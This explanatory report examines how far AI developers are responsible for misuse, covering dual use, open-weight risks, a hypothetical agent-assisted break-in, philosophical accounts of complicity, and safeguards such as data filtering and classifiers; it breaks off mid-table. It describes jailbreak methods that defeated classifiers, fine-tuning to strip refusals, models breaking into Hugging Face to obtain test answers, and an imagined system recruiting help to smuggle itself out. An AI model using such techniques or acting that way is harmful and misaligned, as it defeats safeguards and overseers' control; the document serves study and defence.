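# How far AI developers are responsible for misuse of their systems: prevention by design, early detection and response after an incident

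## What counts as misuse, and at which points can a developer act?

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data. They can then write, translate, program or answer questions on almost any subject. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them and sell access. Many now work as agents, which pursue a given goal through a long series of steps on a computer, using tools such as a web browser, while a person checks on them occasionally or not at all.

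The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes criminal groups and attackers with ties to governments using AI systems in computer attacks, and other people using them for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who did not consent. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it, can act against such misuse before release, while the misuse is happening, and after it has caused harm.

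### Misuse, malfunction and autonomous action

Misuse is the use of an AI system by someone who intends harm or knowingly breaks the rules of use. Someone who has a chatbot write fake letters from a bank misuses it, and so does a customer who agreed not to use it for hacking but hacks with it anyway, even if nobody gets hurt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, defines misuse more narrowly. The user must intentionally instruct the system to take harmful actions, against the developer's intent, which excludes someone who breaks the rules but means no harm.

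In a malfunction, the system makes an error that leads to a result nobody intended. Shah and colleagues call these errors "mistakes" and give the example of an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because the agent lacks the information that the line needs maintenance.

Autonomous action is harm that a system causes in pursuit of some goal, although no user asked for the harm. For example, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, during an internal test, to get the test's answers. The nearest term in the DeepMind plan is "misalignment", where the system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend. The plan uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include even a bias that the model picked up in training. Bengio and colleagues instead classify loss of control over a system under malfunctions.

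Keeping these apart matters in practice because they need different remedies. A developer has to restrict and watch people to guard against misuse, and the system itself to guard against autonomous action. For plain error, which involves no adversary, it can rely largely on ordinary testing. Real events can combine these categories. Shah and colleagues, for example, imagine a system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle a copy of it out of the company. The remedies can also conflict, since a system that reliably does what people want may do it for criminals too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making systems follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other techniques could avoid this.

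### Dual use

A request seldom reveals the intent behind it, because many capabilities are dual use: they serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

Network security is the clearest example. An AI system that finds security flaws in software helps both the staff who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Staff and attackers search for flaws in the same way, and often use the same short test program to prove that a flaw is real. The difference is who owns the server and what they do after finding the flaw.

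Laboratory work with viruses often fails for reasons that only experienced people recognise. In a study that the same assessment cites, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did better than 94% of specialists at working out what had gone wrong in virology procedures. Vaccine researchers need this kind of help, as would someone trying to grow a virus as a weapon. The weapon-maker must still obtain equipment and regulated materials, a physical step with no equivalent in an attack on a computer network, and some experts think these barriers remain high.

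A safeguard is any measure by a developer that makes misuse harder, rarer or less damaging. Because of dual use, every safeguard also burdens legitimate users. For example, a filter that blocks all work on software flaws also blocks the people who repair them. Each legitimate use that a safeguard wrongly treats as misuse is a false positive. Developers sometimes prefer to keep records and review them later rather than block a use. Anthropic justified a new rule on retaining customers' data by pointing out that some abilities of its model Claude Mythos 5 serve "both benign and malicious purposes".

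### Who stands between the developer and the victim

Several organisations may handle a model before it reaches the person who misuses it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists suppliers of computing power and data, developers, hosting services, firms that modify models, app stores and users. Five parties matter most for misuse.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually control |
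|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the model | Training and test results; users' requests only where the model runs on its own servers or a contract gives it the records | Training, form of release, safeguards in the model, accounts on its own service |
| Deployer, which builds a product or service on the model | Its customers, the purpose of the product, activity inside it | Who may sign up, which tools the model can use, extra filters |
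| Host, which runs the model on its machines | Customer accounts and traffic, as far as contracts let it look | Whether the model runs there, and for whom |
| User | The whole plan | The instructions, and what happens to the answers |
| Victim | The effects, often late | Its own defences, such as repairs, passwords and backups |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models, hosts them and runs a store for applications that use them. Here "deployer" means whoever builds the product, although in the European Union's AI Act it means whoever uses a system under their own authority, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains.

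Knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain. Gardhouse and colleagues write that developers have the most technical expertise, while the organisations closer to the user know the setting, and that a developer cannot foresee every risk that appears once its model is used in a particular agent with particular tools. A firm that adapts someone else's model may also know little about how the developer made it, and Williams and colleagues point to research in which further training on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards.

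How much a developer sees of its models' use can depend on a contract. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs models from many companies on its Bedrock service and gives those companies no access to the accounts in which their models run. For earlier Claude models, customers' prompts and the models' answers also stayed with AWS. From June 2026, customers using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs, keep them for 30 days and have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Businesses with sensitive data objected. By September Anthropic was backing away from the requirement for enterprise customers and promising a system that would eventually combine privacy with monitoring, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.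 OpenAI had announced something similar the month before. Customers who qualify for Anthropic's programme can use Bedrock with no retention until the end of 2026. After that, AWS will do the monitoring. It will hold their traffic for up to 30 days so that software can search it for abuse, and it will not share the records with outside developers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

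### Hosted and open-weight models

Training a model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which store what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet without access to its weights. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can watch for misuse, block a request or an account, and withdraw or replace the model. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testing showed that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. That was a malfunction, but a developer can withdraw a misused model in the same way.

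An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but copies already downloaded would keep working. OpenAI also cannot monitor those copies, because it doesn't receive the requests sent to them.

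Blocking fails for a more technical reason: users can remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights. A user can remove those by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They write that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal laborious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of these models as a shared international problem, because the risk crosses borders and no one can reverse a release.

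Open release has benefits. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, independent researchers could study the safety of a near-frontier model. Open release also spreads control over the technology beyond a few firms. Some oversight remains, because a cloud company that runs an open-weight model for customers can still monitor them, although a user who wants to avoid monitoring can move to another machine.

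### Three stages in one attack

A hypothetical case shows where a developer could step in. A user pays for a month's access to an AI agent that runs on a hosted model. The user's target is a company they have no connection to.

On Monday the user has the agent find out which of the company's servers can be reached from the internet, what software each one runs and how old that software is. Security specialists call this reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target and its weaknesses. One server runs an old file-transfer program with a known flaw. On Tuesday the user has the agent write code to break in through that flaw, and the code works. By Wednesday the user has copied thousands of files and has the agent sort them into payroll records, customer data, passwords and contracts, with the most valuable first. Weaponisation means making a general-purpose model a working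 part of an attack, as the user has done here.

Prevention by design is what the developer does before release. Here, it could have trained the model to refuse to write break-in code for a live server unless the user shows a right to test it, or kept the strongest hacking abilities for security firms that it has vetted. Shah and colleagues list both refusal training and restricted access. In this case, design would help most on Tuesday, because Monday's mapping is something the company's own security staff might do every week, and Wednesday's sorting looks like office work.

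Early detection happens while the misuse is under way. A classifier, a program that scores requests, answers or accounts for signs of misuse, might flag the account on Monday for scanning the servers of a company it has no apparent tie to. The evidence is still weak, since the user could be a consultant the company has hired. Tuesday's request makes the pattern much clearer. If an investigator suspends the account before the code is finished, the user may have to start again elsewhere. A suspension on Tuesday night comes too late to prevent the break-in, but it still denies the user help with the files.

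Response begins once harm has occurred. The developer can close the account, preserve the record of what the agent did, and warn the company, which can then change its passwords before anyone uses them. The developer can also repair whichever safeguard failed, but it cannot bring the files back.

The stages are connected, because a developer's response to one attack becomes part of the safeguards against the next. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the web page of the team that investigates misuse of Claude, describes a sequence in which staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it where they can, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they learned with governments and others.

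If the user had downloaded an open-weight model and run the agent at home, the developer would have seen nothing from Monday to Wednesday and had no account to close. Only the developer's choices before release could have made a difference, and the user might have removed the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it over the weekend.

### Kinds of responsibility

After the theft, the company may ask whether the developer was responsible. The question can mean several things.

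Causal responsibility concerns what made a difference. For the model, this depends on whether the break-in would have happened without it and, if so, whether it would have happened that week. An expert might have written the code by hand in an afternoon, while a beginner might never have managed it. Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with an AI system and without it. Several parties can share causal responsibility for one event, including, in this case, the company that left an old program running on a server anyone could reach.

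Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. It depends on what a party knew or should have known, what it could have done, and how burdensome that would have been. Contributing causally to misuse is not enough, since nobody would blame the firm that supplied electricity to the user's computer.

Legal responsibility is whatever a statute or court assigns for an event, and it can be wider or narrower than moral blame. In the United States, negligence is the rule that most clearly covers AI developers, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Negligence law governs activities that pose foreseeable risks of injury, meaning risks that a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected. Where it imposes a duty of care, the developer must take reasonable precautions against harming others. Some legal rules are stricter and make a party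 pay even without fault. The law can set requirements through regulation before harm occurs, as well as allow lawsuits afterwards. A recent California statute bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but does not settle who is liable when a human user chose to commit the crime.

Any of these questions can be asked about the past or the future. A developer can be blamed for what it did up to Wednesday, and it can also have a duty to act on Thursday even if it did nothing wrong, for instance because only its records show which files the user opened. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that risk management suffers when responsibility is separated from practical control, as has happened where software suppliers passed the job of managing risk to their customers. Meeting the later duty does not cancel earlier blame, so a developer that ignored a clear alarm on Monday is still at fault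 for that even if it has repaired the safeguard by Friday.

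## Is a developer to blame for harm that a user chose to do?

In the example above, the user picked the target, gave the instructions and kept the files. Many people would blame the user and stop there. Their argument has a long history in law and philosophy:

1. The user chose to do harm freely, knowing what they were doing.
2. A free and informed choice to do harm breaks the moral link between the harm and anyone who contributed to it earlier.
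3. The developer only contributed earlier, and did not act together with the user.
4. The developer is therefore not to blame for the harm.

### The argument from the user's free choice

A competent adult who misuses an AI system usually chooses to do so freely, but other people involved may not. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes AI agents that use online job platforms to hire people who do not know that their tasks serve a criminal purpose. A courier hired this way has made no informed choice, so blame shifts to whoever instructed the agent.

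The premise that a free choice breaks the link comes mainly from H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, legal philosophers who published a classic book on causation in 1959. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), they held that when one person creates a situation and another freely, deliberately and knowingly exploits it, normally only the second is criminally responsible, unless the two acted together. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule to a man who had handed a drug user a syringe of heroin. It ruled that he had not caused the user's death, because the user had chosen to inject the drug. Civil courts have a related rule, called superseding cause, with its own exceptions.

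The rule rests on the idea that an act can have only one author, so if the user's will governed the break-in, the developer's did not. Hart and Honoré also held that people explain an event by picking out what was abnormal about it. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a fire, which always needs oxygen, though nobody cites oxygen as the cause unless the room should have had none. A general-purpose tool can look like oxygen, since everybody has it and its presence does not explain why this particular crime happened.

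In 2024, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued that the creator of an AI model cannot ensure that nobody uses it harmfully, just as the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor cannot. If the creators of such tools were liable for misuse, he wrote, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could make them. He therefore wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses of models instead of their development.

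A duty to take reasonable care does not require a developer to guarantee harmless use, which Howard is right to say no developer can do. The point about big companies concerns what the law should do, and someone could accept it and still blame a careless developer. The comparison with a word processor is close for an open-weight model on a user's own computer, but much weaker for a hosted model, because the maker of a word processor does not normally receive every page that its customers type. Even the comparison with oxygen can count against a developer. If a model wrote break-in code although its developer had trained it to refuse, the failed safeguard is abnormal and belongs in the explanation of the harm.

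### Three cases

Some simpler cases help to test the argument.

- **The knife factory.** A factory makes kitchen knives and sells many thousands of them through ordinary shops. One buyer stabs a neighbour.
- **The locksmith.** A customer asks for a private lesson in opening one particular model of lock without leaving marks, and wants to know whether people next door would hear. The locksmith suspects a burglary but gives the lesson anyway, and the customer burgles a house.
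- **The workshop owner.** The owner of a workshop rents out a key-cutting machine by the hour. On the workshop camera, the owner sees a customer copying dozens of keys with strangers' addresses on the tags. The owner could switch the machine off from the office, but lets the customer finish, and the customer later uses the keys to steal.

If a free choice breaks the link, it does so in all of these cases. Yet few people would judge the factory, the locksmith and the workshop owner the same way, so either common judgment is mistaken or the argument leaves something out.

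### Does a free choice always break the link?

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, challenges the premise by comparing two imagined killings. In one, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, knowing the shot has an 80% chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing this has an 80% chance of leading to Mouzone's death. Omar freely decides to take revenge and kills Mouzone. Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame for both killings, because the aim, foresight and result were the same. Omar is also fully to blame, since blame is not a fixed quantity that two people have to divide. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a friend who has a 60% chance of carrying out a murder on request with a killing machine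 that has a 60% chance of working.

The people in these examples want the victim dead, and an AI developer typically does not. Blomberg thinks it plausible that people who recklessly or negligently bring about another person's wrongdoing also share responsibility for it, but are less than fully to blame. A user's free choice therefore does not automatically clear the developer, though a developer that was merely careless deserves much less blame than Stringer.

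The philosopher Joel Feinberg replaced Hart and Honoré's rule with a sliding scale: the more expectable a person's reaction is, even a voluntary one, the less it breaks the causal link. *Novus Actus and Beyond* applies this to an English case in which a woman poured acid over a sleeping former lover, who obtained euthanasia in Belgium after long and extreme suffering. The article argues that she caused his death, even though his decision was deliberate and informed, because the attack was overwhelmingly the reason for it. The jury, however, convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

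The acid gave the victim a reason to die, whereas a developer usually gives a user only an opportunity to do harm. *Causation in the Law* suggests that people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they give them an opportunity. This distinction helps developers whose users arrive with a plan, but it helps less when a system encourages the user. Krook recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told an AI companion on the app Replika about a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II and received approving replies. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on Replika's liability.

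Expectation can also be general, based on what people tend to do, or particular, based on knowledge of one person. The knife factory's managers know only that one of their many buyers will probably hurt someone. The locksmith and the workshop owner know something about the particular customer. When a classifier flags an account and an employee reads the alert, the developer's position becomes less like the factory's and more like the workshop owner's.

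### Enabling harm

Even if only the user did the harm, the developer may have to answer for enabling it. Philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and find enabling harm, such as by removing an obstacle or supplying the means, hard to classify as either. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, argues that enabling harm is a way of contributing to it, as when a rich country sells arms to a dictator who terrorises the population. Barry considers knowingly providing the means particularly problematic.

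Some philosophers think that enabling harm is morally no different from allowing it. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues against them, partly by pointing to people who act on the reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. The dispute matters for a developer that weakens a safeguard, perhaps because customers have complained about refusals. If enabling is worse than allowing, the developer needs a stronger justification for removing a safeguard that others have come to rely on than for never having built it.

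This argument gives sensible results only if it requires fairly specific knowledge. If it were wrong to supply a tool whenever some buyer was likely to commit a crime with it, the knife factory would do wrong with every shipment. The factory can reply that nearly all its buyers only want to cook and that it cannot tell which ones do not. The locksmith, who heard the customer's questions, cannot make that defence, and the workshop owner is even less able to.

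### Degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that is causal or potentially causal. It comes in degrees, depending for example on how close the contribution was to the wrong, how often the person made it and whether they could reverse it. People who cooperate in the wrong itself are more than complicit, and each bears full responsibility for it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, sets out their formula:

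blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew that they were contributing and knew that the act was wrong. For a developer that does not share the user's purpose, the second half of the formula is zero, but the first half can still be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a burglary scores 0.5 for badness and a supplier's help scores 0.4 for contribution. A supplier with only a vague idea of what the customer is doing might score 0.1 for responsibility, which gives a blame score of 0.02 (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1). A supplier who watches and understands might score 0.9, which gives 0.18, nine times as much blame for the same help. The knife factory is near the lower figure and the workshop owner is near the higher one.

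Nobody can measure these quantities, and a review of Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* calls the framework "a bit clunky". The reviewer values it more as a way to recognise complicity early. On Lepora and Goodin's view, a person who may have contributed to a wrong already "has a case to answer", even if contributing was the best thing to do in a bad situation. Similarly, a developer can be right to release a useful model that some people will misuse, but must be able to defend that decision.

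The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, whether or not their own part made a difference. An ordinary developer does not participate in its users' crimes in this sense. The workshop owner, who merely looks on, doesn't either, and the locksmith does only if the lesson was part of a joint plan. Someone who builds a model for fraudsters and advertises it to them comes much closer to participating. Kutz's principle therefore covers partners in crime well, but it leaves out suppliers who know what is going on and don't care.

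### Being able to stop it

A person can have a duty to prevent harm they did not cause. Barry treats saving a drowning stranger as a moral responsibility, and argues that affluent people have reason to help the very poor when they can do so at moderate cost. On this view, the workshop owner did wrong by leaving the machine on, even if the customer's free choice means the owner did not cause the thefts.

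Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, goes further and argues that failing to prevent another person's wrong can make someone an accomplice to it. Usually it does not, because people are better placed to avoid their own wrongs than to stop other people's, and would waste effort trying to police everyone. How well placed they are to prevent a wrong depends on such things as what they know and where it happens. The knife factory is badly placed on both counts. The locksmith could at least have declined to give the lesson. The workshop owner was very well placed, with the customer on camera and the machine a few metres away.

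The burden of monitoring can turn this argument in a developer's favour. Watching one workbench takes little effort, but checking the conversations of millions of people is expensive and intrusive, and most of them have done nothing wrong. False positives add to the burden. A developer should count these burdens on legitimate users as well as its own expenses, but not the loss of a criminal's subscription fee. It also cannot escape the duty by refusing to look. If the workshop owner had unplugged the camera to avoid learning what customers did, that alone would be a reason to blame the owner.

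The cases differ on five factors:

| Factor | Knife factory | Locksmith | Workshop owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Some buyer will do harm some day | This customer is probably planning a burglary | This customer is preparing thefts now |
| Specificity of help | A tool for any kitchen | A technique for one model of lock | Copies of particular people's keys |
| Continuing control | None after the sale | None after the lesson | Can stop the machine at any moment |
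| Cost of prevention | Very high: vet every cook or stop selling | Low: one lost fee | Almost nothing |
| Available anyway? | Yes, in most kitchens | Perhaps, from books or videos | Perhaps, at another workshop |

Changing one detail at a time shows how much each factor matters. If the customer had shown the locksmith convincing papers from a property manager, the locksmith would have made an honest mistake. A general class on how locks work would be easier to defend than a lesson on one lock, even if the same customer attended. Without a remote switch on the key-cutting machine, the owner could still have called the police but could not have stopped the copying as easily. If the only way to catch key-copiers were to search every customer's bags, many people would think the owner was right not to try.

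The factors also depend on one another. Control is of little use without foresight, because an owner who doesn't know what is on the bench has no reason to switch the machine off. A supplier who can foresee misuse but can't control how the tool is used can only decide whether to supply it.

### "Someone else would have supplied it"

Suppliers sometimes treat the fact that a buyer could go elsewhere as a complete defence. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen describes how politicians defend arms sales by arguing that the regime would get its weapons from somewhere anyway, so the sale makes no morally relevant difference. An AI company could likewise say that a criminal it refuses will turn to a competitor or an open-weight model.

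The defence is often factually wrong. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) argues that arms sales to oppressive regimes often leave the victims worse off than they would otherwise have been. A substitute may cost more, arrive later or work less well. The key-copier who has to find another workshop may meet an owner who calls the police. For AI, much depends on how easy it is for blocked users to switch to another system.

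If an equally good substitute really is available, however, consequentialists have little to object to, because they judge actions only by their results. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of university course notes, attributes this view to Jonathan Glover and illustrates it with a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that someone else would take.

Barry rejects that conclusion with an example in which ten people, acting separately, dump waste into a river, and a woman downstream dies of poisoning. Any five loads would have been enough to kill her, so none of the ten made a difference to whether she died. If that were an excuse, all ten could use it, and nobody would be responsible for her death. Gardner objects that a dealer can justify a sale by pointing to other sales it prevented only if the dealer sold in order to prevent them, and an arms dealer who uses the defence clearly did not.

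An AI company might say that it does have such a reason, because less careful developers would take its place and do more harm if it stayed out of the market. This is a serious argument for building a model, and it gets stronger as the difference in expected harm grows. But it depends on the company being more careful, so it cannot excuse a missing safeguard.

If the same help is easy to get elsewhere, that weakens a developer's duty to prevent misuse more than it excuses a supplier who knowingly helps a particular person do wrong. A developer has little reason to adopt a burdensome measure that stops nobody, such as refusing to give basic facts that any search engine would return. But a locksmith who knowingly teaches a burglar to pick locks would still be to blame if the burglar could have taken the same lesson across the street.

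### Who is responsible inside the company?

The locksmith is one person, but a large AI company may have thousands of employees. Suppose one team measures a model's hacking ability, another trains it to refuse, and another decides how suspicious an account must look before the classifier raises an alert. An executive approves the release. Months later, a contractor with a long queue of alerts closes the one about Monday's scan without reading it properly.

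In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", which is that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. He argued for judging each individual by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

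*Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk by Kutz, explains why it is difficult to hold individual members of a large group responsible. People commonly assume that they answer only for harm that they made a difference to and could control, and every member of a large group may be able to deny both. Kutz's principle is that people share responsibility for what they intentionally do together. It applies poorly to a developer and its criminal users, but much better to the developer's employees, who do intend to build and release the model together. An engineer who knowingly takes part in a reckless release shares responsibility for it, even if a colleague would have done the same work.

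A company of thousands should therefore give particular people the authority to delay a release or suspend an account, and make sure everyone involved knows who they are. Managers are also responsible for how they divided the work. If nobody saw both the test results and the alerts, someone chose that arrangement or failed to notice it. Outsiders can blame the company without first finding a guilty employee, because the company could have combined what its employees knew separately.

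A further worry is that nobody may be responsible at all. Krook traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that it is hard to hold manufacturers responsible for machines whose behaviour they can neither predict nor control. Deliberate misuse normally leaves no such gap, because the user is guilty, even if nobody can identify them. But Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that AI can create four different gaps, and only one of them concerns blame:

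- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot explain their actions to those affected, for example because engineers do not understand why a model refused one request and complied with another.
- **Public accountability:** public institutions cannot get an adequate explanation, for instance because a company keeps its test results secret.
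- **Active responsibility:** people do not know what they ought to prevent, or lack the means or motivation to prevent it.

When a user is to blame for the harm, there is no culpability gap, but other responsibility gaps can remain. To close them, a large company has to study and record why its safeguards fail, let outside bodies examine those records, and give its staff clear duties with enough time and authority to carry them out. For example, a contractor with a long queue may have a clear duty but too little time to fulfill it.

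### Blame before release, during use and after harm

Before release, a developer of a general-purpose model is most like the knife factory, because it can foresee kinds of misuse but does not know who will commit them. Its blame depends on whether it looked for those kinds of misuse and took the precautions that were worth the burden on legitimate users. It becomes more like the locksmith if it adds abilities that are useful mainly for attacks, or sells to a customer whose plans look suspicious. A developer that publishes a model's weights knowingly gives up the power to step in later. It cannot fairly be blamed for failing to step in after that, but it has to justify giving up this power when it decides to publish.

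While a hosted model is in use, the user's free choice can be a weak excuse for the developer, because the developer's own servers are doing part of the work and it can stop them. How much blame the developer deserves still depends on what it knows. Suspending every account that behaves ambiguously would harm many honest customers, but ignoring a request that clearly points to harm is much harder to defend. Where a cloud company runs the model and keeps the records to itself, that company is the one able to see the misuse.

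If the developer was at fault for the harm, Barry's view of people who contribute to harm implies that it has a stringent duty to compensate the victim. If it leaves the account open or doesn't fix the safeguard, it may also become complicit in the next attack, which it can foresee much better than the first. Even a blameless developer should warn the company if it can easily do so, for the same reason that a bystander should.

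## How much misuse can be designed out before release?

The developer of a general-purpose model can foresee that some users will misuse it, so any blame it bears depends partly on the precautions it took before release. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, add classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, and reserve the riskiest capabilities for vetted users. A developer that hosts its model can use all four measures, but one that releases the weights can in practice rely only on the first two, which are built into the weights.

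### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can search the training text for dangerous material and leave it out, because a model can give users little information about a subject missing from its training. This is difficult because the text may contain hundreds of millions of documents, and a crude filter also removes ordinary science.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the method by training several models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small for a modern model. The filter searched every document for words connected with biological weapons, such as "pathogen". The researchers removed documents with two or more of these words, about 8% of the total, from the main training text. For the last phase of training, they also tried a less strict filter, in which a small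 classifier checked the suspicious documents and kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers tested the models on public biology questions that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous knowledge. They did not test whether the models could help anyone make a weapon. Many of the questions were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when chance was 25%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer without reading them. When the models could not compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

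The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the kind of biology the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier protections. Even without an attack, further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those earlier protections, but it did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models.

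O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand training steps is still not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good text to train on, since the biology collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

A user can defeat filtering more simply by supplying the missing knowledge. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. An agent with web search could find such an abstract by itself, although the user could probably have found it too. A second technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of a topic, prevented the models from using the abstract. No combination of protections tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

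Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. The researchers suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abuse. Hacking is a harder case than virology because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it, and a developer could hardly remove those skills from a model it sells to programmers. Even in biology the evidence is mixed. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not withstand fine-tuning.

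The weakness can be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users can consult.

### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training comes after the main training. The developer gives the model many examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to decline similar requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but the model also declines some harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

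Unlike filtering the training data, refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote research in which fine-tuning typically added only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. This helps explain why people who have the weights can remove refusals so easily.

Users of a hosted model cannot alter its weights, but they can try a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests to get round the model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated test on chemical weapons in which a Claude model with no safeguard except its own refusals blocked only 14% of jailbreak attempts. This shows that refusals alone offer little protection against someone who has looked up a few jailbreak techniques. The figure does not measure how often the model refuses plain harmful requests, because every attempt in the test was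 designed to defeat safeguards.

More capable models do not automatically refuse more reliably. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the AI Security Institute's testing, compared models' scores on capability tests with their resistance to jailbreaks. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement in some models to their developers' engineering work on safeguards.

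### Classifiers that block requests and answers

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put separate programs around it. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example conversations of both kinds, and the researchers varied them by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak tricks. They used these conversations to train two classifiers. One checked each request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it mid-sentence. If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the list and retrain the classifiers.

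Their main target was the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with nearly all of them, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous than a universal one.

The 2025 work contains two experiments, each on a different version of the system. In the first, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, this prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. The second experiment used automated attacks to test a more practical version, which refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for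 the model alone. This version refused a tolerable extra 0.38% of real users' requests and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It did not go through the long human test.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the earlier design again and found serious weaknesses. In 695,000 attempts, testers found 13 methods that got the model to answer most of the forbidden questions, and four were universal. Broadly, the attackers scattered a request through harmless text or had the model disguise its answer, so a classifier that checked only one side of the conversation could miss the meaning. These methods also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one cut its accuracy from 74% to 32% and another cut it to 49%. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

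Their new design judges the answer together with the request. It saves computing by checking in two stages. First, a very cheap program called a probe reads the activity inside the model while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier, and for those conversations the system combines the two results:

final score = (0.55 × probe score) + (0.45 × classifier score)

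| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
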